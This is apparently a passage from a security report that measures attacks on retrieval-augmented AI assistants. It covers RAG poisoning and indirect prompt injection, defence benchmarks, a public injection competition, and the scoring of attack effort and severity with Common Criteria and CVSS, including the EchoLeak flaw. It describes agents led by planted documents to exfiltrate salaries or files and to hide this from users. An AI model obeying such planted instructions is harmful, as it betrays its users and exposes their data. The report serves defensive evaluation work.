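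The next table shows the percentage of target questions from Natural Questions on which each attack succeeded. The three defences on the right were tested on the original version.

| Attack | Original | Medium expansion | Large expansion | InstructRAG | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Targeted** | | | | | | |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62 | 11 | 3 | 57 | 31 | 5 |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 64 | 15 | 5 | 56 | 28 | 6 |
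| Prompt injection, black-box | 94 | 16 | 8 | 41 | 28 | 3 |
| Prompt injection, white-box | 97 | 14 | 10 | 36 | 28 | 5 |
| AGGD | 51 | 4 | 0 | 42 | 23 | 4 |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 89 | 14 | 0 | 53 | 25 | 3 |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88 | 50 | 20 | 62 | 26 | 4 |
| **Denial of service** | | | | | | |
| JamInject | 85 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 53 | 1 |
| JamOracle | 87 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| JamOpt | 59 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
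| **Trigger-based** | | | | | | |
| AgentPoison | 99 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 49 | 2 |
| BadRAG | 35 | 1 | 1 | 15 | 30 | 1 |
| Phantom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 |

The expanded datasets reduced attack success more than most of the defences did. In the original dataset, the retriever usually found only one passage with the correct answer, which left room for planted text. The expansions added more correct passages that matched the questions more closely, so planted passages reached the generator less often and appeared alongside more contrary evidence when they did. CorruptRAG-AK held up best because each of its planted texts can work on its own.

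False claims and planted instructions need separate tests because a defense can reduce one threat much more than the other. InstructRAG, which has the generator reason about which passages are useful, cut the success rate of black-box prompt injection from 94% to 41%, but cut that of black-box PoisonedRAG, which plants false claims, only from 62% to 57%. Both attacks aimed for a wrong answer, so these results don't show how well InstructRAG would stop an instruction to misuse a tool.

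RobustRAG processes passages separately before combining the results, which limits the influence of any one passage. TrustRAG groups similar passages to find suspicious ones, then resolves conflicts in the remaining evidence. TrustRAG reduced every attack's success rate to 6% or less here, but it may also have harmed ordinary answers. Phantom had no effect on the undefended assistant, which answered 99% of Phantom's target questions correctly. With TrustRAG, accuracy on those questions fell to 82%.

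The Phantom row shows another problem with counting refusals as attack successes. Phantom's success rate rose from zero to 14% with RobustRAG, probably because the defence made the assistant refuse more often. To check this, testers should run the same questions through the defended assistant without any planted documents.

Two filters that looked for statistically unusual text or vectors had almost no effect on any of the attacks. Changing the generator helped only sometimes. Among ten models from 2025 or earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted best, but black-box prompt injection still succeeded 65% of the time and CorruptRAG-AS 85% of the time.

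Zhang and colleagues also tried six more elaborate RAG designs, which retrieve in sequence, follow several retrieval paths, decide when to retrieve, or retrieve repeatedly. Documents planted for the basic design often worked against these too. FLARE was more resistant because it retrieves only when needed. Attacks were also less successful in longer conversations, where the assistant rewrote each question using earlier messages, so the planted text matched less closely. Assistants that search images or use retrieved examples to plan actions remained vulnerable.

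### How later defences perform

TrustRAG's low attack success rates don't hold against attacks that account for reranking. Nie and colleagues tested one such attack, CRCP, against TrustRAG, InstructRAG and two other defences. With GPT-4o, it succeeded on 69% to 84% of questions across three datasets, compared with 89% to 92% without a defence. Nie and colleagues used different generators and pipelines from Zhang and colleagues, so the change in TrustRAG's performance isn't due to the attack alone.

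*RAGSentinel* (2026) points out that an attacker controls the wording of a planted document and can make it fluent, relevant and plausible. Many defences rely on planted text looking unusual. *Protection Is Not One Event* cites an experiment in which an attacker with access to model internals raised detectors' miss rate for planted documents to about 96%. According to Xu and colleagues, few defence papers include tests against attackers who know the defence.

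Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) did run such a test in *TRIS*. Their defence groups passages using a second embedding model, looks for structural signs of planted text, and has a language model check the evidence for consistency. When an attacker reworded documents to avoid the structural check, adding the consistency check reduced the attack's success rate from 32% to 15% on Natural Questions and raised accuracy on clean data by 18 percentage points. The consistency check also added about 16 to 19 seconds per question, which most users of a staff assistant would find too slow.

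As a defense, combining keyword search with vector search takes relatively few resources. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), it reduced the share of attacks that got their documents retrieved from 38% to zero, in 50 trials on a technical question-and-answer collection. When the attack targeted both kinds of search, it succeeded in 20% to 44% of trials. An operator could still use the combination as a first layer, but shouldn't rely on it against someone who knows how the search works.

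*RAGuard* (2026) compares the answer based on all the retrieved documents with answers that each leave one document out. This can identify a single document with an outsized effect, but it requires generating an extra answer for each document. Without a defence, its test attacks on plain keyword search succeeded at most 1.1% of the time when 30% of the collection was poisoned. The researchers have yet to test it against PoisonedRAG, which they name as a priority.

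### How realistic are the experiments?

A planted document sometimes competes with few genuine ones, although the expanded datasets in RAG Security Bench cast doubt on this as a general assumption. A supplier's bank details may appear in only one record, while the company's hotel limit may appear in a policy, a travel guide and an introduction for new staff. Adding correct, consistent documents on important subjects can help, but outdated copies would give the generator conflicting evidence.

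Experiments also usually have only one attacker. *Needle-in-RAG* notes that success rates from such tests can mislead when several people plant competing answers. This matters more for public web pages about a popular product than for an internal expense policy.

Ten of the 13 attacks in RAG Security Bench also require the attacker to know the target question. The three trigger-based attacks don't, but each requires access to the retriever's internals, and for AgentPoison the attacker must also know the contents of the knowledge base. Their success rates on Natural Questions ranged from 0% to 99%, so poisoning isn't always harder when the attacker doesn't know the question. An employee can also guess many questions, such as how much the company pays for a hotel, without special access. Small differences in wording may still affect retrieval, which is why the earlier example used 100 versions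 of one question.

Defence research relies on known targets even more than attack research does. Xu and colleagues found that 31 of 64 attack papers study attacks on unknown future questions or records, compared with 2 of 56 defence papers. A defence that performs well on a fixed list of questions may therefore miss an attack on a whole subject.

Knowing the collection also helps an attacker. In a preliminary case study in *Semantic Chameleon*, attacks copied unchanged from other collections all failed on 156,000 documents from a network-security company, while attacks adapted to those documents always ranked first or second. An ordinary employee can already read most of the staff assistant's documents, so they can adapt an attack much more easily than an outsider.

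The most disputed assumption is that the attacker can write to the knowledge base. Published success rates usually leave this step out, but a real attacker may lack an account, or an editor may remove the attacker's file before anyone asks the relevant question. Schneider notes, for example, that an attacker needed an account in the same workspace to exploit the flaw that researchers disclosed in Slack's AI assistant in 2024.

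But many assistants let people add to the knowledge base as part of their normal function, as the staff assistant does through its shared folder. *DenialRAG* (2026) lists Wikipedia, indexed web pages, company wikis, shared documentation and material imported from other organisations as possible entry points. An attacker can publish a web page without any access to the assistant. If the assistant indexes incoming email, anyone who knows an employee's address can add text to the knowledge base.

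The answer therefore depends on the source, and operators can change it by limiting which sources the assistant uses for each subject. If the staff assistant answers expense questions only from a folder that the finance department controls, a false hotel limit in the shared folder can't affect those answers, however well it matches the question. Few published defences work this way. Most attack papers in Xu and colleagues' survey start with planted content, but only four of the 56 defence papers focus on securing the knowledge base or tracing failures to stored documents.

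## How much effort does each path take, and how reliably does it work?

An employee who can already add files to the shared folder needs no extra effort to gain access, while an outsider may spend weeks looking for a way in. The attacker does this work once, however many attempts follow. Other burdens, such as waiting for an answer or risking detection, recur with every attempt. A tester should record one-time and recurring burdens separately, because an attack that takes a long time to prepare can be very easy to repeat.

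### What an attacker pays once and what each attempt costs

Fixed effort consists of getting access, learning about the system and preparing a method. Per-attempt effort consists of the questions themselves, the time they take, any fees and the risk of detection. Let F be the fixed effort, c the effort per attempt and p the chance that an attempt succeeds. An attacker who keeps trying needs 1/p attempts per goal on average, so the expected effort for m goals is

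F + m × c/p.

This assumes independent attempts and equally difficult goals, which is often wrong, as shown below.

Suppose a plain request for a salary row takes one minute, needs no preparation and works 2% of the time. Each row then takes 50 minutes on average. A better method takes 20 hours to develop, but its one-minute attempts work half the time, so each row takes two minutes on average. This saves 48 minutes per row, which makes up for the preparation time after 25 rows. For a single colleague's salary, the plain request is faster, even though its success rate is 25 times lower.

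Attackers can also reuse their preparation against several targets. The attacks that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed on tasks from a simulated office workspace also worked in simulated travel, messaging and banking environments. An attacker may therefore not need detailed knowledge of each new environment, which would reduce the effort per target.

Unlike the other paths, planting requires the attacker to write a file only once, after which each relevant question from a colleague acts as another attempt. In the earlier hotel example, a planted page changed 30% of answers, so ten questions would produce three false answers on average without further work by the attacker. He can also test the page by asking about hotels himself, which looks like ordinary use. However, the file stays in the folder, where an editor can find it and perhaps see who added it.

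### The five factors of attack potential

Security laboratories have long had to rate the effort an attack takes, and many do so under the Common Criteria, a set of international standards for evaluating products. The standards call the effort needed to exploit a weakness "attack potential". To measure it, the Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) assigns points for five factors and adds them up.

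| Factor | What it covers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 4 for up to a month, rising to 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | General knowledge of the technology and of attack methods | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Information about this particular product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
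| Window of opportunity | How much access the attack needs, and the risk of detection during it | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Hardware and software | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

An attacker with "Basic" potential can succeed at an attack that totals 0 to 9 points. The higher bands are Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19), High (20 to 24) and beyond High (25 or more). If the available window is too short for the attack, the evaluator treats the attack as impossible and does not score it.

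The factors can partly replace one another. An expert may need less time than a layman, and a layman with a downloaded tool may need little expertise. Common Criteria instructs evaluators to rate exploitation using the combination that takes less effort. It also cautions that the point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting to the technology.

In the worked example, an attacker guesses another user's access number at an unguarded terminal. The number must have at least four digits, with no repeated digits or simple sequences, so there are 5,026 possible four-digit numbers. The terminal locks after repeated failures, which limits the attacker to 60 guesses an hour. Guessing a four-digit number takes 2,513 attempts on average, or about 42 hours. A layman can do this within days using standard equipment, and the attack scores one point.

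### Rating the three paths on the staff assistant

The next table applies these points to four attacks on the staff assistant. The attacker is an employee, who in the bypass attack is a manager allowed to see average salaries but not individual ones. The ratings are illustrative judgements.

| Factor | Direct extraction: the system prompt | Guardrail bypass: one salary past the output filter | Reaching: the salary table, with its permission rule missing | Planting: a false hotel limit |
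|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Expertise | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **0** | **5** | **0** | **11** |

Direct extraction takes an afternoon of asking questions. Guardrail bypass scores higher for effort because the manager has to learn how the filter reacts, and a log of blocked answers may expose him if he tries too often. If the permission rule is missing, retrieval abuse takes only a plain question about pay. If the rule works, no question can retrieve the table, so the effort should be recorded as "infeasible" rather than given a high score.

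Planting scores highest because the page must survive chunking and reranking, compete with internal documents that outsiders can't read, and stay in the folder until a colleague asks. But the total depends on debatable ratings. If a layman could write a page that works, the score would fall from 11 to 8, which would move planting from Enhanced-Basic to Basic. The three points for restricted knowledge also overstate the attacker's effort, because he is an employee who can already read the travel policy. *Model the System from Adversary Viewpoint* (Idrees, Roudier and Apvrille, 2014) accounts for this by adding location to the attacker's profile, since an insider already has legitimate knowledge and access.

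### Where the factors fit language models poorly

All four attacks fall in the lowest two bands, so the bands barely distinguish them. Any attack that takes less than a day scores zero for time, so five minutes of asking questions scores the same as eight hours. A tester can keep the five factors as a checklist but should record actual hours, questions and fees next to them. Evaluators of other technologies also adapt the method. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), for instance, includes a factor for access to samples of the device.

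A more serious difficulty is that attacks on language models depend partly on chance. Someone who guesses access numbers is certain to succeed within 5,026 guesses, because every wrong guess rules out one number. When a language model refuses a request, the same words may still succeed on the next try, or may never succeed. Common Criteria leaves unlikely chance events out of its basic model, although an evaluator may use them to justify a different rating. It also assumes that investigating a weakness produces a step-by-step script that works on another copy of the product, but with a language model the script may fail when repeated on the same copy.

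The expertise levels also fit poorly, because the attacks mostly use ordinary language and are easy to share. Someone who copies a method from a website needs little of the skill it took to discover it. Knowledge of the target can also change during the attack, so a bypass gets a lower effort score once the employee has extracted the system prompt. Common Criteria allows for this in general terms, noting that one vulnerability may make another easier to exploit.

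None of the five factors directly covers what the victim has to do. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) added user interaction as a sixth factor when they assessed attacks on assistants built on Google's Gemini models. They adapted a cybersecurity standard from the car industry, scored each factor from 0 to 3, and averaged the scores. A high score here means an easy attack, the reverse of the Common Criteria scale.

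Most of their attacks began with an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document, and took effect when the victim asked the assistant about it. By their definitions, such an attack scores 3 each for equipment, window of opportunity and preparation time, and 2 each for expertise, knowledge and user interaction. The average is 2.5, above the 2.4 they call "very likely". If the victim must also type in personal details, user interaction scores 0 and the average drops to about 2.2, or "likely".

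Nassi and colleagues then estimated the combined effect of several defences. They assumed that an attacker would now need advanced AI skills, a cluster of graphics processors, knowledge of how the defences work and months of preparation. The average score fell to 7/6 (about 1.17), just under the 1.2 limit for "unlikely". One more point on any factor would have raised it to "moderately likely". The new scores are also expert estimates, because the researchers didn't attack the defended assistant to measure the effort needed to succeed.

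Simpler scales also leave out how often an attack succeeds. *Securing Educational LLMs* (Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) rates an attack's complexity as low if it takes one simple step, medium if it takes several steps without specialised techniques, and high if it requires special skills or deep knowledge of the system. This scale is quick to apply, but it can give the same "low" rating to an attack that works every time and one that works once in a thousand attempts, so effort scores need to be reported with measured success rates.

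### Four meanings of reliability

"Reliable" can mean at least four things when people describe an attack, and an attack may be reliable in one sense but not another.

| Sense | Question | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Per attempt | How often does a single try work? | One-shot success rate |
| Within a budget | How many goals does the attacker reach in k tries? | Best-of-k success rate, with k stated |
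| Across goals and systems | Does the method work on targets it was not developed for? | Success on goals, models and document collections kept out of the preparation |
| Over time | How long does the method keep working? | Success of the same attack, rerun on a schedule |

Exploiting a missing permission rule can be reliable in the first two senses, because the retriever returns the salary table whenever the question resembles it closely enough. The same question may fail at another company whose developers remembered the rule. By contrast, a request for the system prompt may fail many times in one session, but Serpa and colleagues' survey found that some version of it works on most models.

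### Why an average success rate misleads

People often put the average success rate into the best-of-k formula, which assumes that all goals are equally difficult. The table compares three hypothetical sets of goals with the same average one-shot success rate of 20%.

| How difficulty varies | One-shot rate | Goals reached in ten tries | Goals on which two tries both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal has p = 0.2 | 20% | 89% | 4% |
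| Half the goals have p = 0.4, the rest never yield | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| A fifth of the goals always yield, the rest never do | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Repeated tries help a lot in the top row but not at all in the bottom row, where every goal that can be achieved is achieved on the first try. For a given average success rate, the best-of-k figure is highest when all goals are equally difficult, because each further try adds less to a goal that is already easy. Calculating best-of-k from the average therefore gives an upper limit, provided the tries at each goal are independent.

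A limit on questions per hour would slow down the attacker in the top row but hardly affect the one in the bottom row. To stop the second attacker, the operator has to find out what the vulnerable fifth have in common. Perhaps those salary rows also appear in an unprotected project file.

Distinguishing the three cases takes at least two attempts per goal, as the last column shows, and more attempts make the differences clearer. A tester should therefore publish the number of successes for each goal along with the average.

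CAISI's repeated-attempts experiment shows the effect in real data. It used AgentDojo, a test framework in which an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) works on a legitimate task and encounters data containing planted instructions. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the planted task. The five planted tasks ranged from sending an untrusted recipient a harmless email to emailing out a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom.

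Making 25 attempts at each task instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. On a single attempt, some tasks had success rates well above the average and others far below it. If every task had a 57% chance of success on each independent attempt, the probability of all 25 failing would be 0.43^25, or less than one in a billion, and the success rate would have been practically 100%.

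In the simplest mixture that fits both figures, the attack succeeds about 71% of the time (0.57/0.80) in 80% of cases and never in the other 20%. Other mixtures also fit, so this is only an illustration. Some cases resisted all 25 of CAISI's attempts. Only the model's randomness varied between those attempts, so an attacker who changed the method might have broken some of the resistant cases too.

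### What the injection competition measured

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports on a public competition that is the largest recent source on effort. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by planting instructions in the emails, files and web pages that AI agents were processing. The researchers excluded a small pilot round and tested 13 models in 37 scenarios, or 29 for models that couldn't read images. To count as a success, most attacks had to make the agent perform the harmful action and give no sign of it in its reply to the user.

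The 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts work out to one success in about 31 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent 1 in 31.4 chance of success, an attacker making 31 attempts would succeed at least once only about 63% of the time. In practice, the chance varied between attempts for several reasons.

An attacker's chance of success depended heavily on the model. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts (one in 200) against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% (one in 12) against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Success also varied by scenario. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios, but Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13, despite about 12,000 attempts. Nobody broke Claude Opus 4.5 in the other 24, so the competition results can't show how many attempts a success would take there.

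The figure of 31 attempts per success includes both the search for working methods and their reuse. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted only about a quarter of their attempts. Of those submissions, 13% succeeded. Many of the unsubmitted attempts were presumably experiments, which were partly the one-time work of developing a method. Once someone had a method, further successes took less effort. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

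The 50 most active participants made about 88% of the attempts and had a similar share of the successes. If largely the same people account for both shares, their successes came more from persistence than from a higher success rate per attempt. The average success rate mostly reflects how a small, motivated group performed, so an occasional attacker might do better or worse.

Some conditions made the attacks easier than they would be in practice. Participants saw the whole conversation, knew exactly which action to cause, and faced no separate guardrails, because the organisers had asked for these to be switched off. But having to hide the attack from the user made success harder. The researchers describe the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, and caution against reading them as rates of real attacks.

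CAISI's experiment and the competition both tested agents. A plain RAG assistant has no tools and only answers questions, so an attacker can make it give a false answer but can't make it take a harmful action. Neither test required the planted text to be retrieved ahead of competing documents, so their results come closest to measuring the second factor in a planted document's success, the chance that it works once retrieved. If a retriever returned the document for only 40% of questions, as in the hotel example, a success rate of one in 31 would fall to one in 78.

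### Whether an attack carries over to other systems

After the competition, the researchers selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against all the models, including those they had originally succeeded on. Attacks often failed when repeated on their original model. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the reruns succeeded. A tester who succeeds once in many attempts should therefore repeat that exact attack several times before calling it reliable.

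Attacks transferred between models mostly in one direction. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while attacks found on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reaches the same conclusion and adds that resistance did not consistently follow a model's general capability. Practising on a weak public model takes an attacker little effort but may not help much against a strong one. If an operator replaces a strong model with a cheaper one, attacks developed for the old model are likely to work on the new one.

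Whether an attack that works on one assistant will work on another depends on more than the generator. Qi and colleagues found that some document-extraction attacks lose most of their effect when the attacker guesses the wrong embedding model. The success of a planted page depends on which other pages in the knowledge base compete with it for retrieval, and those differ from company to company. A plain question that exploits a missing permission rule doesn't depend on the embedding model or the competing pages, so it works on any assistant missing the same rule.

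### How long an attack keeps working

A planted document works until somebody removes it, a better match outranks it, or the operator stops using its source. A request that gets past a filter works until the filter or the model changes, and the attacker usually has no warning of either. An attacker can exploit a missing permission rule until someone adds the rule. Information that has already leaked is harder to take back, because the operator can change a password but can't make a colleague forget a salary table.

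Suppose employees ask the staff assistant about hotels 20 times a month, and the planted page makes 30% of the answers false. If the page stays up for three months, it produces 20 × 0.3 × 3 = 18 false answers. If an editor removes it after a week, it produces one or two. In this example, checking new files every week would prevent about as many false answers as leaving the page up for three months but cutting the attack's success rate from 30% to 2.5%. A one-shot success rate doesn't account for how long the page stays up.

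Model updates can make old attacks less effective. The competition's researchers tried its 2,679 attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not taken part, and 16% succeeded, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison slightly favours the newer model, since participants had found 344 of the attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But even if all 344 had worked again, about 37% of the others must have succeeded on the older model, so the update clearly weakened these attacks. The test doesn't show how well Gemini 3 Pro would resist attackers who spent three weeks on it.

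A tester can measure how long attacks keep working by saving the successful ones and rerunning them after every change to the model, the filters or the index. Rerunning them also catches faults that return, for example when a rebuilt index loses its access restrictions.

### How certain a measured rate can be

A test in which no attack succeeds doesn't prove that the true success rate is zero. If the rate is p and the n attempts are independent, the chance of no success is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

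(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If 100 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%. To claim a rate below 1%, a tester needs about 300 attempts, all of them failures. The approximation is slightly too high for small tests. With ten failed attempts it gives 30%, but the exact limit is 26%.

Repeated attempts at the same goal rarely provide independent evidence about other goals. In the common test described earlier, the attacker made ten scored attempts on each of 40 salary rows. If all 400 fail, the formula gives a limit of 0.75%. But if the attempts on any given row either all succeed or all fail, nine of the ten add no information. The test then has only 40 independent results, and the limit rises to about 7%, as given earlier for 40 goals.

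Most cases lie between these extremes. Statisticians describe them with an effective sample size,

n / [1 + (t − 1) × ρ],

where t is the number of attempts per goal and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same goal, from 0 for none to 1 for identical results. With n = 400, t = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the effective size is about 108 and the limit about 2.8%. A test without any successes can't reveal ρ, so the tester should publish the limits for both 400 and 40 results. Extra goals are then worth more than extra attempts at the same goals.

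Clustering widens the uncertainty of other rates as well. If 80 of the 400 attempts succeed, the rate is 20%, with a margin of about 4 percentage points either way if the attempts are treated as independent and about 12 if each row is treated as one result. Analysts can estimate the right margin by repeatedly resampling the data at random and measuring how much the rate varies. They need to draw whole rows, because drawing single attempts would hide the clustering.

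The competition's published intervals need the same caution. For agents that call software tools, the success rate was 4.82%, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. That is about as narrow as the interval would be if every attempt were treated as independent. But the attempts came from a limited number of people working on at most 18 such scenarios, and many reused the same methods, so the interval is too narrow as a forecast for different attackers or tasks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* recommends evaluating each attack several times and resampling the results in future rounds.

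## How severe is each kind of success?

Severity is the harm a successful attack does, regardless of the effort it took. An employee who gets the staff assistant to reveal its system prompt may have harmed nobody, but if the prompt contains a database password, the same effort may have exposed the data of everyone in the company. To judge severity, a tester can ask what was lost, whose it was, how many people the loss affects, and whether anyone can undo it.

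Security specialists distinguish loss of confidentiality, when someone learns what they shouldn't; loss of integrity, when information becomes wrong; and loss of availability, when people can no longer use the system. The table applies the four questions to five ways an attack on the staff assistant could succeed.

| Success | What the victims lose | Whose it was | How many people it affects | Whether anyone can undo it |
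|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt without secrets | A little confidentiality | The operator's | Hardly anyone | Hardly necessary |
| System prompt with a database password | Confidentiality, and possibly integrity and availability | Everyone with a record in the database | Up to the whole company | The operator can change the password but can't recall copied records |
| Salary table, through a missing permission rule | Confidentiality | Colleagues' | Everyone listed in the table | No |
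| False hotel limit in a planted page | Integrity | The company's | Everyone who asks before an editor removes the page | Mostly |
| Planted page that makes the assistant refuse safety questions | Availability | Staff who need the answer | Everyone who asks | Yes, unless someone has already been hurt |

Some of these losses can be estimated in money. In the earlier hotel example, a page that stayed up for three months produced 18 false answers. The false limit was 80 euros too high, so if every answer led to one night at the higher price, the company would lose 18 × 80 = 1,440 euros. The harm from a leaked salary table can't be bounded in this way, because its readers can pass it on.

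### Why it matters whose session the attack acts in

An employee who gets the assistant to state a false hotel spending limit in his own session deceives nobody, because he knows it is false. If a planted page produces the same answer in a colleague's session, she may believe it and book a room on that basis.

The session also limits what an attacker can read. When the permission rules work, the generator in the employee's own session receives only the system prompt and documents his account can access. A personnel officer's session can also access the salary table, so an instruction in a planted page takes effect with her access. She has no reason to suspect anything, because she asked an ordinary question. The attacker still needs a way to get the data out of her session, whereas data leaked into his own session is already on his screen.

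An attacker can harm others even from his own session. If the index has dropped the access restriction on the salary table, he can read his colleagues' salaries. If the assistant has a tool that edits shared records, he can also change what everyone else sees. A tester should therefore record both whose account the attack used and who owns the data that was exposed or changed.

### How CVSS turns a flaw into a number

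Software companies usually publish severity as a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, a US-based non-profit for incident-response teams, maintains the system. Version 4.0 came out in November 2023, but many records of flaws in AI assistants still use version 3.1. In that version, an analyst chooses a value for each of eight factors, and a formula turns the values into a base score.

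| Factor | What the analyst decides | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close the attacker must be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 (0.68 for low and 0.5 for high if the scope changes) |
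| User interaction (UI) | Whether another person must take part | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the harm crosses into something with its own separate access control | Unchanged or changed |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) | How much of each the victims lose | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

The first four factors measure how easy the attack is:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

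The three losses combine into a single figure L:

L = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

If the scope is unchanged, the impact is 6.42 × L, and the base score is impact plus exploitability. If the scope changes, the impact is

7.52 × (L − 0.029) − 3.25 × (L − 0.02)^15,

and the base score is 1.08 times the sum of impact and exploitability. In both cases the score can't exceed 10, and the analyst rounds it up to one decimal place. If the impact is zero, so is the score. Scores up to 3.9 count as Low, 4.0 to 6.9 as Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as High and 9.0 or more as Critical.

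### Two cases on the staff assistant

In the first case, an employee asks for the system prompt and gets it, but it contains no secrets. In the second, he adds a page with hidden instructions to the shared folder. A personnel officer later asks a question that retrieves this page and the salary table, and the assistant sends a colleague's salary to a mailbox the employee controls.

| Factor | Harmless prompt leak | Planted page that sends out a salary |
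|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | Low | High |
| Privileges required | Low | Low |
| User interaction | None | Required |
| Scope | Unchanged | Changed |
| Confidentiality | Low | High |
| Integrity | None | None |
| Availability | None | None |
| **Exploitability** | **2.8** | **1.3** |
| **Impact** | **1.4** | **4.0** |
| **Base score** | **4.3 (Medium)** | **5.8 (Medium)** |

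For the prompt leak, exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.84 and impact is 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41. They add up to 4.25, which rounds up to 4.3.

For the planted page, exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.68 × 0.62 = 1.30. Only confidentiality is lost, so L is 0.56 and the impact is 3.99. The base score is 1.08 × (3.99 + 1.30) = 5.71, which rounds up to 5.8.

The two cases fall in the same severity band, although one harms nobody and the other exposes a colleague's pay. The planted page has almost three times the impact, but it loses points in the base score because the attack is harder to carry out. In a comparison that already measures effort and reliability, the impact figure is the better measure of severity because the base score would count the attack's difficulty a second time.

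Several of the choices are debatable. The scope changes in the second case because the salary table belongs to the company's file store, which has its own access rules and serves other programs. If the table sat in a database that only the assistant used, it would count as part of the assistant under FIRST's rules, and the scope would not change. The attack complexity is high because the page has to survive chunking and outrank other documents. An analyst who expected the page to work every time would choose low, which would raise the score to 6.8.

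The score for the harmless leak is even less stable. An analyst who sees no restricted information in the prompt would set the confidentiality loss to "none", which gives a score of zero. Another might rate the complexity as high because the request works too unpredictably, which gives 3.1, in the Low band. FIRST defines low complexity as meaning that the attacker can expect repeatable success, and a request that a language model refuses four times and grants the fifth fits neither low nor high complexity well.

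The CVSS environmental score is a partial remedy. The organisation running the software calculates it, and can weight each kind of loss by 0.5 or 1.5 depending on how much harm that loss would do. If the company gives a low weight to the prompt's confidentiality and a high weight to the salaries' confidentiality, the scores become 3.6 (Low) and 7.9 (High). But the high weight is meant for losses that would probably be catastrophic for the organisation or its staff, and not every company would consider the disclosure of one salary that serious.

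Even the environmental score leaves out two of the four questions. FIRST places the number of customers, financial losses and public sentiment outside the scope of CVSS. CVSS also has no factor for whether victims can undo the harm. Its "remediation level" factor records whether a fix for the flaw exists, but a fix doesn't help anyone whose data has already leaked.

### EchoLeak: one flaw with two scores

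EchoLeak, named by researchers at Aim Labs, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails and documents. According to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, an attacker could have used it to extract chat histories, documents and files from SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Field Effect reports no evidence that anyone exploited it. In this report's terms, the attack is indirect prompt injection through a planted document, in this case an email.

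The public record, CVE-2025-32711, contains two base scores (GCVE, 2025). Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 (Critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database, run by the standards agency NIST, rated it 7.5 (High). Both rated it as a low-complexity network attack that needs no privileges or user interaction and causes a high loss of confidentiality but no loss of availability. They differ on scope, which Microsoft set to "changed" and NIST to "unchanged", and on loss of integrity, which Microsoft set to "low" and NIST to "none".

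The formula shows how much each choice contributes. The last column adds a third choice, on which Microsoft and NIST agreed.

| Scope | Loss of integrity | Score if no user takes part | Score if a user must take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None | 7.5 (NIST's rating) | 6.5 |
| Unchanged | Low | 8.2 | 7.1 |
| Changed | None | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| Changed | Low | 9.3 (Microsoft's rating) | 8.2 |

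Changing the scope raises NIST's score by 1.1 points, and a low loss of integrity raises it by another 0.7. The record gives no reasons for either choice. Microsoft's view of the scope fits FIRST's definition if Copilot and the company's documents have separate access controls, but an analyst who treats Microsoft 365 as one system could defend NIST's view. On integrity, Microsoft may have counted the attacker's control over the assistant's behaviour, while NIST may have counted only changes to stored data.

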